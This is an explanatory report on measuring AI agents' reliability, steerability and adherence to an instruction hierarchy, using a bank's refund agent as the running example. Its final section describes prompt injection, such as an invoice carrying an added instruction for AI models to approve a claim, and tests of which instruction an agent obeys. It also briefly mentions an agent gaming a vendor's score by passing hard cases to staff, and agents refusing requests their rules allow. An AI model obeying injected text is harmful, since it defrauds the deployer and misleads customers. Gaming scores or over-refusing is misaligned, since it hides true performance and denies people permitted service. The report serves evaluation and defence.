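Finally, the claim needs to state when it stops applying. A new model version, a reworded instruction, an extra tool or a change in refund policy each creates a system or task that nobody has tested. Customers may also start to complain about something new. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment, so the bank will have to devise much of its own monitoring for these changes.

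### Whether the test measures the property

A vendor can make all seven decisions and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social science methods for detecting this problem to computer systems. It calls an unobservable property a *construct* and sets two requirements for any measurement of one. The first is reliability, which means that similar inputs give similar results. One model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

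*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Even a perfectly repeatable test can lack it. For example, some American health systems used the cost of patients' care to estimate who needed care most. Black patients tended to have less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients, and in one model they made up only 18% of the patients selected for extra help.

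Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which apply to the refund agent as follows:

- Face validity: the results look plausible to people who know the work.
- Content validity: the test covers the whole property and nothing else. A test of "trustworthy" that checks only payments omits what the agent tells customers.
- Convergent validity: the results agree with established measures, such as the bank's own audit of the same cases.
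- Discriminant validity: the results do not track some other property, such as how politely the agent writes.
- Predictive validity: the results forecast related outcomes outside the test, such as successful appeals.
- Hypothesis validity: the results fit well-founded expectations, for example that complaints involving two currencies are harder.
- Consequential validity: using the results does not cause harm. If the bank pays the vendor by the score, the vendor may make the agent pass every difficult case to an employee.

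These are matters of degree, so a vendor cannot tick validity off. It has to argue for it.

Many published tests come without an argument that they measure what they claim to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A keyword search, a language model and then 29 expert reviewers selected these from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the 445, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

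Another weakness was that 12.3% of the benchmarks drew their tasks only from data that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A vendor who tests the refund agent on tidy sample complaints from its own sales demonstrations runs the same risk.

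When two of the review's coders read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which sellers often cite, so its figures describe academic practice up to 2024, and the sellers' own tests could be better or worse.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the bank needs. It breaks "reliability" into twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of its two benchmarks simulates airline customers who want refunds and booking changes. The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. Most models performed well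 when tools failed, but many did noticeably worse on reworded requests. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases.

Even these results cannot establish a low failure rate for any model. Rabanser and colleagues had only 26 airline tasks left after discarding those with errors, and a model that passed all 26 could still have a true failure rate of about one task in nine.

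### How many clean trials a claim needs

That last figure comes from a short calculation. If an agent's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

So 300 clean trials support a claim of "under 1%", which still allows up to 100 failures a day at 10,000 daily requests. The bank's threshold of 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean trials. By the same rule, Pieces's claim of "under 1 in 100,000" would have needed 300,000 summaries.

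One wrong refund in 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. A plan that permits no failures would also reject many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of what the bank allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A larger test would let the bank accept more of these agents, since up to four failures in 10,000 trials would still support "under 0.1%".

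The vendor must choose the number of trials in advance and report all of them. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the vendor runs twenty batches of 300 and publishes only the best, it has about a 63% chance of publishing one with no failures.

An agent's average success rate doesn't show how consistently it handles the same complaint. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row if the runs are independent. Another agent with the same average might always succeed on 95% of complaints and always fail on the other 5%, so it would handle 95% of complaints correctly all eight times. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the bank can find the kinds of complaint it fails on and send them to employees.

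Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times, recording the share of successes *s*, and averaging (2*s* − 1)² over all tasks. With enough runs, the agent that fails at random scores 0.81 and the agent that always fails on the same complaints scores 1. NIST found a real case of different behaviour behind the same average. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but they answered each table question more consistently across attempts than each logic question.

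### Related trials

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, but test sets often break that assumption. Suppose the vendor writes 30 complaints and has a model reword each one ten times. If the agent mishandles a complaint because of its subject, it will probably mishandle all ten versions. In the worst case, the 300 trials count as only 30, and a test with no failures supports a claimed failure rate of "under 10%" instead of "under 1%".

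Miller measured the effect on benchmarks with grouped questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the groups roughly tripled the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so someone who ignored the grouping would need about nine times as many questions to get the precision they thought they had. Miller's correction adds a term for how strongly the scores within each group are correlated.

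That correction does not help when every trial succeeds, because the scores do not vary and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. In that case, the bank should count complaints instead of runs, and include no more than one complaint from each customer.

Running the same complaint several times is still useful because it exposes an agent that handles it correctly only sometimes, but each further repeat soon adds little precision. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, asking each one twice instead of once removes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. The evaluator should first average the runs for each question, then calculate the uncertainty across questions.

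### Graders that make mistakes

The bank can compare payments with its ledger automatically, but somebody has to judge whether the agent explained a customer's rights correctly. Evaluators increasingly give such work to another language model. It makes mistakes in both directions, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for them. The evaluator needs two figures: *a*, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and *r*, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the grader accepts a share *g* of all the answers in the test, the corrected score is

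(*g* + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1)

The formula works only if *a* and *r* add up to more than 1, meaning that the grader does better than guessing.

Suppose the grader accepts 93% of the agent's explanations in 1,000 conversations. The bank's staff then test the grader on 100 correct explanations and 100 wrong ones. It accepts 96 of the correct explanations and rejects 80 of the wrong ones. The corrected score is (0.93 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.80 − 1), or about 96%. The raw score was too low because most explanations were correct, so the grader had more chances to reject a correct explanation than to accept a wrong one. For a poor agent, the raw score would be too high.

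The correction also shows how uncertain the bank's estimate is. The 95% confidence interval around the raw score extends about 1.6 percentage points either way. With the method of Lee and colleagues, which includes the uncertainty about the grader, the interval runs from about 91% to 100%. A vendor could not honestly advertise "over 95% accurate" on this evidence, and having the grader mark more conversations would not change that. The vendor would need more human checks, mainly of correct explanations, because the uncertainty about *a* contributes most here.

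Those checks may not carry over to the next version of the agent. A grader can be more lenient with one model's style than with another's, which is why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks evaluators to justify using the same grader error rates for several models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that automation draws evaluators towards testing whatever properties a machine can easily score.

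Human reviewers also miss errors, so the bank can plant known errors among the cases and count how many its reviewers find. If they catch nine in ten, the upper bound after a test that finds no other errors rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.9*n*), so the bank needs about 3,300 complaints to support "under 0.1%".

### Average cases, worst cases and attackers

All these calculations concern average performance on requests like those in the sample. The average can look good even when the agent often fails a small group of customers. If 2% of complaints are in Polish and the agent gets half of those wrong but everything else right, its overall failure rate is 1%. A random sample of 300 would include only about six Polish complaints. To claim a failure rate under 1% for Polish speakers, the vendor needs about 300 complaints in Polish.

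Worst-case performance is the poorest result across a stated range of conditions, such as every language the bank supports, or each tool failing in turn. The worst case can also mean the most serious failure. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would get a good average. No tester can try every input, so the bank relies on limits outside the model, such as the €100 ceiling, for inputs that haven't been tested.

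An attacker deliberately looks for requests that make the agent fail, so the bank can't estimate his chances from the failure rate on ordinary requests. If a trick works on average once in 1,000 attempts, he has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Once he finds a trick that works reliably, he can repeat it, and the payment ceiling won't stop him from collecting fifty refunds of €100. The bank also needs a limit on each customer's total refunds.

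A claim about attackers should specify who attacked the system, what they knew about it, how long they had, and how many attempts they could make. "Five specialists who had read the agent's instructions spent 200 hours and obtained no wrong refund" is useful, but it can't be converted into a failure rate, because a sixth specialist might have had a better idea. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their study, so a good result on their metrics is no evidence that an agent can resist prompt injection.

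### Building a safety case

The bank now has several tests and at least two hard limits, and needs to know whether together they show that the system is safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and rail. The claim states what is true of the system, the evidence consists of test results, records and designs, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims are divided into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to settle.

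The bank's main claim could be that wrong refunds in ordinary use will cost it no more than €1,000 a day on average. This follows if the bank gets 10,000 requests a day, at most 0.1% of them go wrong, and each error costs no more than €100. The bank might add claims about deliberate abuse and about detecting problems.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above €100 goes out without an employee's approval | The payment tool's code and settings; attempts at €100.00, at €100.01 and in other currencies | Another way to pay, such as a fee waiver that bypasses the tool |
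| Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary requests end in a wrong refund | 3,400 random complaints with no wrong refund; the reviewers' record on planted errors | A kind of complaint that was missing from the sample |
| No customer gets more than €200 a month without an employee's approval | Tests of the limit with repeated requests | A customer with several accounts |
| Staff notice quickly if the agent gets much worse | A daily check of 300 random requests | Reviewers who approve cases without reading them |

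The last claim uses the earlier arithmetic in reverse. If the failure rate rises to 1%, a day's sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refund.

This layout makes it easier to see what a change affects. If the bank raises the ceiling to €200, the estimated failure rate may no longer hold either, because the agent will now decide cases that it used to pass on. The method's weakness is that the people who apply it usually want to reach the conclusion, and can leave out a danger without noticing. For example, nothing in the table covers an agent that wrongly tells customers they have no right to a refund. That error would save the bank money, so the main claim would remain true while customers lost out. An independent reviewer should spend as much time looking for missing claims as checking the evidence for the listed ones.

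### The vendor's claim, rewritten

The vendor's slogan was "controllable and trustworthy". A version that the bank could check would be longer:

> Reviewers found no wrong refunds among 3,400 requests handled by release 4.2 of the refund agent, with the model version, instructions and tools listed in the annex. We drew the requests at random, one per customer, from those the bank received in English between March and August 2026. The reviewers caught nine in ten of the errors we planted. Allowing for errors they missed, we put the rate of wrong refunds on such requests below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The agent turned down 4% of valid claims. Unless an employee approves it, the payment software blocks any refund that is above €100 or would take a customer's total for the month above €200. The 0.1% figure does not cover customers who try to deceive the agent. It lapses on 1 March 2027, or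 earlier if anyone changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the refund policy, or if a daily check of 300 requests finds three or more wrong refunds.

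## Can a user get the output they ask for?

The bank's refund agent also writes to customers. Suppose the bank wants every letter to stay under 120 words, mention the appeal deadline exactly once, sound fairly formal and be easy to read. If nobody gives the agent conflicting instructions, whether it complies is a question of steerability. A program can check the word count and the deadline. Formality and ease of reading take more work to test because they are matters of degree and changing one often changes the other.

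### Instructions that a program can check

Zhou and colleagues released IFEval in 2023. According to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer test, IFEval was the first benchmark of how well models follow instructions. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three constraints. *SEIF* (2026) gives the examples of writing more than 400 words and using a given keyword exactly three times. A short program checks the constraints, so the results do not depend on a fallible grader.

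Testers usually report two scores. The instruction-level score is the share of individual constraints that the model satisfies, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which it satisfies all of them. The bank needs the prompt-level score, because a letter of the right length is useless if it omits the deadline.

Longer instructions are harder to follow completely, and instructions for working agents are long. Those in AgentIF, a benchmark that draws on 50 real applications, average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. If failures are independent, an agent that satisfies each of twelve constraints 95% of the time would satisfy all of them only 54% of the time. To satisfy all twelve 95% of the time, it would need to satisfy each one about 99.6% of the time.

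IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, and developers have had years to train on them. IFBench, a 2025 benchmark, therefore uses new types, 58 according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints, meaning they had learned those types better than the general skill. So a high IFEval score is weak evidence that an agent will follow one of the bank's unusual house rules.

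The same paper acknowledges that many things users ask for have no answer that is easy to verify, and that checkable constraints can seem contrived. Some later benchmarks use criteria written by experts instead. *LIFT* lists AdvancedIF, with 1,645 prompts and an average of six to ten criteria, and ComplexConstraints, with up to 40 criteria on each of 75 public prompts. *LIFT* itself adds constraints that apply to only part of an answer, as when the bank bans figures only from the letter's opening paragraph. *ComplexIF* (2026) combines multiple constraints with conversations of several turns. These tests are closer to real work, but anyone using expert criteria must again account for the grader's mistakes.

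Even if the letter meets the word limit, the bank doesn't know whether it could get any length it wanted, or what else in the letter changed when the agent shortened it.

### Reachable and controllable outputs

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, address the first of these with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes towards a target. They describe a conversation with a model in these terms:

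- The *initial state* is the text that the conversation starts from, such as a customer's complaint. Each later state is a reply from the model.
- The *input* is whatever the person in control can vary, such as the bank's instruction to write with a formality of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The *readout* is a fixed rule that turns a reply into a measurement, such as a program that scores formality.

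The *reachable set* for one complaint contains every measurement that some sequence of inputs can produce within a given number of turns. The *controllable set* contains the measurements that the bank can reach from every complaint. If the agent always replies formally when a customer mentions a lawyer, casual replies are outside the controllable set, even if they are reachable from most complaints.

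Both definitions concern what some input can achieve, even if nobody would think to use that input. For example, suppose an agent reverses the scale, so that a request for 0.2 produces 0.8 and a request for 0.8 produces 0.2. It can produce every level of formality from any complaint, so it is fully controllable, yet it gives the bank the opposite of what it asks for. This agent lacks *calibration*, the agreement between requested and actual values, which Cheng and colleagues measure separately by the average error and by the correlation between request and result. Calibration matters more to a user who wants to ask for something and get it, but a vendor that advertises "controllable" in the control-theory sense has not promised calibration.

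### Estimating the controllable set

Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the controllable set by sampling. The tester first divides the scale into *N* bins and chooses a tolerance γ, because a model that writes text can't hit every decimal exactly. The tester also chooses a small probability *p*, and ignores any bin that random inputs hit less often than that. The procedure is then as follows:

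1. Draw a starting prompt at random.
2. Draw an input at random, run the conversation for the chosen number of turns, and score the final reply.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are *m* scores for that starting prompt. Every value within γ of a score counts as reached.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for *k* starting prompts.
5. Keep only the values that the model reached from all *k* of them.

Two theorems give the sample sizes. The first says how many scores the tester needs for each starting prompt:

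*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ_R/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

Here δ_R is the accepted risk of missing at least one bin. The formula extends the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule for clean trials to several bins. If each random input hits any given one of the *N* bins with probability *p* or more, the chance that *m* attempts miss at least one bin is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. Setting this bound equal to δ_R gives *m*.

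The second theorem gives the number of starting prompts:

*k* ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Requiring success from every starting prompt would be too strict to test, so up to a share α of them may fail. If fewer than a share 1 − α of starting prompts can reach a value, the chance that it appears in all *k* sets is below (1 − α)ᵏ. The tolerance ε is the maximum acceptable total weight of values wrongly included in the estimate, and δ_C is the risk of exceeding it. The whole result holds with confidence at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ.

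For the bank's letters, ten bins of width 0.1 cover the formality scale. The bank ignores bins that random inputs hit less than 5% of the time (*p* = 0.05) and lets 10% of complaints fail (α = 0.1). It sets ε = 0.1, δ_C = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001. Then:

- *m* = log(0.0001) / log(0.95) = 179.6, so the bank needs 180 scores per complaint.
- *k* = log(0.005) / log(0.9) = 50.3, so it needs 51 complaints.
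- The total is 51 × 180 = 9,180 conversations.
- The confidence is 0.95 × 0.999⁵¹, or about 90%.

Neither formula refers to anything inside the model, so the bank could run this test on a closed model that it rents. The first theorem is also conservative. In a check on one small model, it gave a sample size of 104 at 95% confidence, but about 40 samples were enough.

The number of scores needed rises quickly when the bank cares about several properties together. Five properties with ten bins each have 100,000 combinations. If all were possible and equally likely, *p* could be no higher than 1 in 100,000, and the bank would need about 1.8 million scores for each complaint. In practice many combinations never occur, which reduces this number, but Cheng and colleagues still describe complicated cases as an open problem. They suggest using fewer bins, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

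### Errors in the estimate

The estimated set can be too large. The 51 complaints may all happen to allow a casual reply when many others would not, and the theorem shows only that this is unlikely. The tolerance can also enlarge the set. With γ = 0.1, a single reply that scores 0.5 marks every score from 0.4 to 0.6 as reached, including scores that the agent may never produce.

When α is above zero, the estimate can leave out a value that belongs in the set, although Cheng and colleagues write that it never does. The bank's α allows 10% of complaints to fail, so a level of formality that the agent can reach from 95% of them belongs in the set. But if the other 5% never produce it, that level has only about a 7% chance of staying in the estimate after all 51 comparisons. A value's presence in the estimate is therefore good evidence of control, but its absence shows only that at least one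 sampled complaint did not lead to it.

The guarantee also applies only to the starting prompts, inputs and readout that the tester sampled or chose. The tester has to sample again if customers begin to write in Polish, because the starting prompts then come from a different population, or if the bank buys a new formality scorer, because the same letters then get different scores.

The method can't show that no input will make the agent write something abusive, because random inputs don't indicate what an attacker would try. The sample also has to be larger than the paper's example suggests. For a test of whether prompting can control a model's toxicity, the paper gives 2,204 samples, but the first formula gives 5,073 with the same settings.

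### Experiments on formality, numbers and images

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on three small language models that anyone can download: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Each has three to four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the main experiment, they asked for a story with a given level of formality. After each attempt, they automatically sent the model the requested score, the actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal.

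Without examples, none of the three models covered the whole range of formality within five turns, and all of them tended towards formal text. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than Gemma3-4B, with a median error of 0.09. Both did better with five examples and one turn than with no examples and five turns of feedback, while the reverse was true of SmolLM3-3B.

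The feedback often led the models to overshoot instead of settling on the target. In one conversation, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 96.31%. Its first attempt was an elaborate restatement of the instruction and scored 99.72%. Its next four were variations on "Kindly proceed to the designated location", all of which scored above 99.6%, and the last was identical to the second. This failure doesn't lower the controllability result, because the scores are within the tolerance of ten percentage points, but a user who had explained four times that the text was too formal might still be dissatisfied.

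Results on one task did not predict results on another. With five examples and five turns, the models covered these shares of the range:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Incomplete | Complete | Complete |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | Incomplete | Complete | Incomplete |

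On the word-length task, Qwen3-4B often used stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. In the last row, SmolLM3-3B usually produced an even or odd number as requested, but it missed full controllability because its success depended on the starting prompt. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* incorrectly reported that the model "fails completely" at this task. The best argument for measuring controllability as well as average accuracy is that a high average can hide this sort of unevenness.

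In these experiments, "not controllable" applies only to the wording tested. The researchers varied the requested value but not the rest of the prompt, and they checked by hand that some input could produce stories at both ends of the formality scale. A better prompt might therefore have widened the range.

Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, larger models controlled formality better, though most of the gain in calibration came among the smallest models. Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Choosing both the request and the result at random would give an error of 0.33, so the largest model was only about a quarter better than chance. Qwen3-4B had an error of 0.09 when given examples and feedback, which suggests that a good prompt helps more than a larger model on this task.

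The gap between control and calibration was wider for image generators. The researchers asked for pictures of 0 to 20 objects, in 80 categories, and counted the objects with an object detector. The best generator, FLUX-s, produced more objects when asked for more, with a correlation above 0.9, but its median error was about 3.5 objects. Some of that error may come from the detector.

They also asked for images with a given percentage of colour saturation. FLUX-s and another generator, SDXL, produced images across the entire saturation range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Changing the percentage in the prompt changed the image, but the saturation did not follow the requested percentage. The paper's main text calls saturation "not controllable", while its detailed results describe both generators as controllable in theory but badly calibrated. The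 second description fits the paper's definitions.

The study left out frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, as The Decoder notes, so it doesn't show how well a user can steer the most capable commercial models. Larger models did better in the tests, which gives some reason to expect better results from frontier models. But that trend comes from one family of models, and the gains were already shrinking at the sizes tested.

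### Side effects

Suppose the bank asks the agent to make a letter easier to read, and the agent does so but also makes it chatty. The letter would pass an instruction-following test. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that would count the unrequested chattiness as an error. It scores each text on several attributes and treats the scores as coordinates, so the original text, the request and the result are points in space. The *steering error* is the distance between the request and the result.

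They then split the error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is how far the result overshoots or falls short in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. *Orthogonality* measures side effects as the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total movement.

For example, the bank's letter scores 0.8 for reading difficulty and 0.7 for formality. The bank wants a difficulty of 0.5 and the same formality, but the agent returns a letter with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.5.

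- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22.
- The requested change was 0.3 and the letter fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33.
- The letter moved 0.2 in each direction, a total distance of 0.28, so the side-effect score is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

Chang and colleagues scored texts for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas so that grading errors would not be counted as model errors. They set 32 goals for each of 64 passages from news stories, novels, Reddit posts and plot summaries, which gave 2,048 requests such as "make this slightly more formal". The models tested included several versions of GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

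Llama-3.3-70B, the largest Llama model tested, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing targets at random. Larger models were better calibrated. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455. Side effects hardly improved with size, and even Llama-3.3-70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718. That is close to the score in the bank example, where the unwanted change to the letter was as large as the one the bank asked for.

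The researchers conclude that language models "are not steerable", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. An error of 0.452 is much better than chance. Each request also involved changing three of the four attributes at once, so part of the side-effect score comes from changing the right attributes in the wrong proportions, which many users would forgive. The researchers also deliberately gave rare combinations of goals the same weight as common ones, so the test is good at finding weaknesses but doesn't show how often an ordinary user would be disappointed.

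The models had a specific problem with rare combinations. Hard-to-read texts are usually formal, and the models kept the two qualities linked even when the user wanted to separate them. Llama-3.3-70B had a steering error of 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. The bank's request for formal but easy-to-read letters is of the second kind.

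Neither adding "don't change anything else" to the prompt nor giving more detailed instructions solved the problem. Generating several versions and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, slightly lower than the 0.429 that the much stronger GPT-4.1 reached with one. So the small model could produce suitable texts but rarely did on the first try. Further gains required many more attempts, since each doubling lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The user also needs an automatic way to pick the best version, which is easy for reading difficulty but hard for tact.

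Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, on a simpler task that involved only reading difficulty and formality. The mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 when choosing the best of 128 attempts by the original model. Nearly all of the gain came from better calibration. The side-effect score was 0.147 before training and 0.160 afterwards. The score before training is misleadingly low because the original model copied the source text in 13% of cases, and unchanged text has no side effects.

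When the researchers rewarded only the absence of side effects, the side-effect score fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463, worse than returning the text unchanged. When they rewarded only calibration, side effects more than doubled. Training a model on yes-or-no checks of single instructions is similar to rewarding only calibration, so better benchmark scores could come with more side effects.

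### Prompts and internal activations

So far, control has meant writing better requests, choosing among answers, or training the model. *Activation steering* is an alternative that changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. At each layer of the network, the text so far exists as a long list of numbers, the *activations*. A common method, DiffMean, averages the activations for texts that show some trait, such as formality, and subtracts the average for texts that lack it. The difference is a vector *v* that points towards the trait. During writing, the operator adds a multiple of it to the activations *h* at one layer:

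*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

In this formula, α is the strength of the intervention and is unrelated to the α in the sampling theorem. The method is appealing because it lets a user adjust a number instead of the wording of a prompt.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared activation steering with prompting at three levels of detail in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*. The broadest level sets a general aim, such as expressing personal autonomy. The middle level specifies how to do it, for instance by presenting decisions as the speaker's own. The finest level requires a particular expression, such as the word "self-authored". They tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 mini grade each answer from 0 to 4 on the requested trait, instruction following and fluency. They combined the three grades with a harmonic mean, so a low grade on any one of them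 sharply lowers the combined score.

On personality traits, plain prompts scored 2.99, 3.21 and 3.17 with Gemma-2-9B, from the broadest level to the finest. DiffMean scored 3.10 at each of the first two levels and 0.05 at the third. A more elaborate method that learns its vector by training scored 2.12 at the third level, still below the prompt. So activation steering can match a prompt for a general attitude, but fails when the bank wants a specific phrase in the letter. A language model did the grading, but grading error could hardly explain a drop from 3.10 to 0.05.

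The steering strength is also difficult to set. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) produced 1.42 million steered answers with three models of about two to three billion parameters, covering 150 traits and 50 prompts. The trait did not appear when the strength was too low, and the answer became incoherent when it was too high. In one example, a model steered too strongly towards emojis responds to a question about what machine learning is with only a row of emojis.

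Across all the strengths tested, 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. These averages include settings that were too weak or too strong, so an operator who tunes the strength for each trait should do better. But the best setting varied considerably between traits, and one method needed values about twenty times larger on two models than on the third. Surface features such as capital letters and emojis were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7% to 15%. Fan and colleagues could predict with moderate accuracy, from the first few words of an answer, whether an attempt would fail, so an operator could avoid generating every answer in full.

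A vector that works on one version of a model may not work on another. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) applied activation steering to copies of one model saved at successive points in its training. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and remained hard to control.

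Customers of closed models usually can't change the model's activations, because the provider runs the model and returns only its output. A bank that hosts an open model can change them, and might do so to make all its letters a little warmer. For the word limit and the appeal deadline, it would do better to put the requirements in the prompt, have a program check each letter, and request another version of any that fails.

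## Does the model obey the right party and stay within its permissions?

When the refund agent writes a letter to the bank's specification, only the bank is giving it instructions. In its other work, the agent also reads customers' messages and attachments, which can contradict the bank's instructions. For example, one customer may insist that the €100 limit does not apply to him. Another may send an invoice to which somebody has added an instruction for AI assistants to approve the claim.

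Developers handle such conflicts by ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI's chain of command puts the company's own rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's, and last any text that reaches the model through a tool, such as a web page or an attachment. The agent should therefore follow the bank's limit over the customer's objection, and the customer's actual request over anything in the invoice.

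### The instruction hierarchy

The ranking goes back to Wallace and colleagues' *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which compares a language model to a computer's operating system. An operating system gives ordinary programs limited rights, and only the kernel, its core, has full access. Language models treated every instruction as if it had the kernel's rights, so a sentence in an attachment could count for as much as the deployer's rules. Wallace and colleagues proposed that models should follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of privilege, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

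That later paper extends the hierarchy to five levels and argues that a violation is more serious when it overrides a higher-ranked rule. For example, an agent that lets an attachment cancel the bank's payment rules makes a more serious mistake than one that lets an attachment change the tone of a letter. A test that counts each as one failure hides this difference. The paper also repeats the common explanation that the problem persists because language models have no built-in mechanism for telling instructions from data. Training makes a model more likely to respect the ranking, but the model can still follow low-ranked text over a higher-ranked rule.

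### Setting two levels against each other

A tester can find out which instruction a model follows by giving it the same task twice, once with only the higher-ranked instruction (the reference condition) and once with a contradictory lower-ranked instruction added (the conflict condition). *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does this with XIH-Bench, a benchmark of 78,894 test cases. The conflicts are between the deployer and the user, the deployer and text from tools, or the user and text from tools. The cases cover four subject areas and six languages, and the two instructions can be in different languages.

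The reference condition is needed because models also break rules that nobody has contradicted. Suppose the bank requires every letter to mention the appeal deadline. The agent does so in 90 of 100 letters when customers say nothing about it, and in 72 of 100 when they ask it to leave the deadline out. Without the first figure, the bank would blame the customers' requests for all 28 omissions, although about ten would have happened anyway. The bank can report the drop, which is 18 percentage points, or divide the second figure by the first, which gives 0.8. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes the second method for a benchmark called IH-Benchmark. For IHEval, an older benchmark, the same paper combines strict and loose scores, so the two benchmarks' results are not on the same scale. Its tests also switch off the models' separate thinking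 step, so a customer who leaves that step on may get different results.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, 2026) sorts conflicts into seven categories according to what the higher-ranked instruction required. Several models resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than they resisted instructions that changed the language or the facts of an answer. An agent like this might refuse an attachment's instruction to pay out, but still give the customer a false deadline from the same attachment. The bank's payment ceiling would not prevent that. Stronger wording in the higher-ranked instruction helped, though how much depended on the model and on how the conflicting instruction arrived. McCauley concludes that a high overall score can hide weaknesses in particular kinds of conflict.

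As with refunds, the bank should also count how often the agent turns down requests that its rules allow, such as a customer asking for a reply in German.

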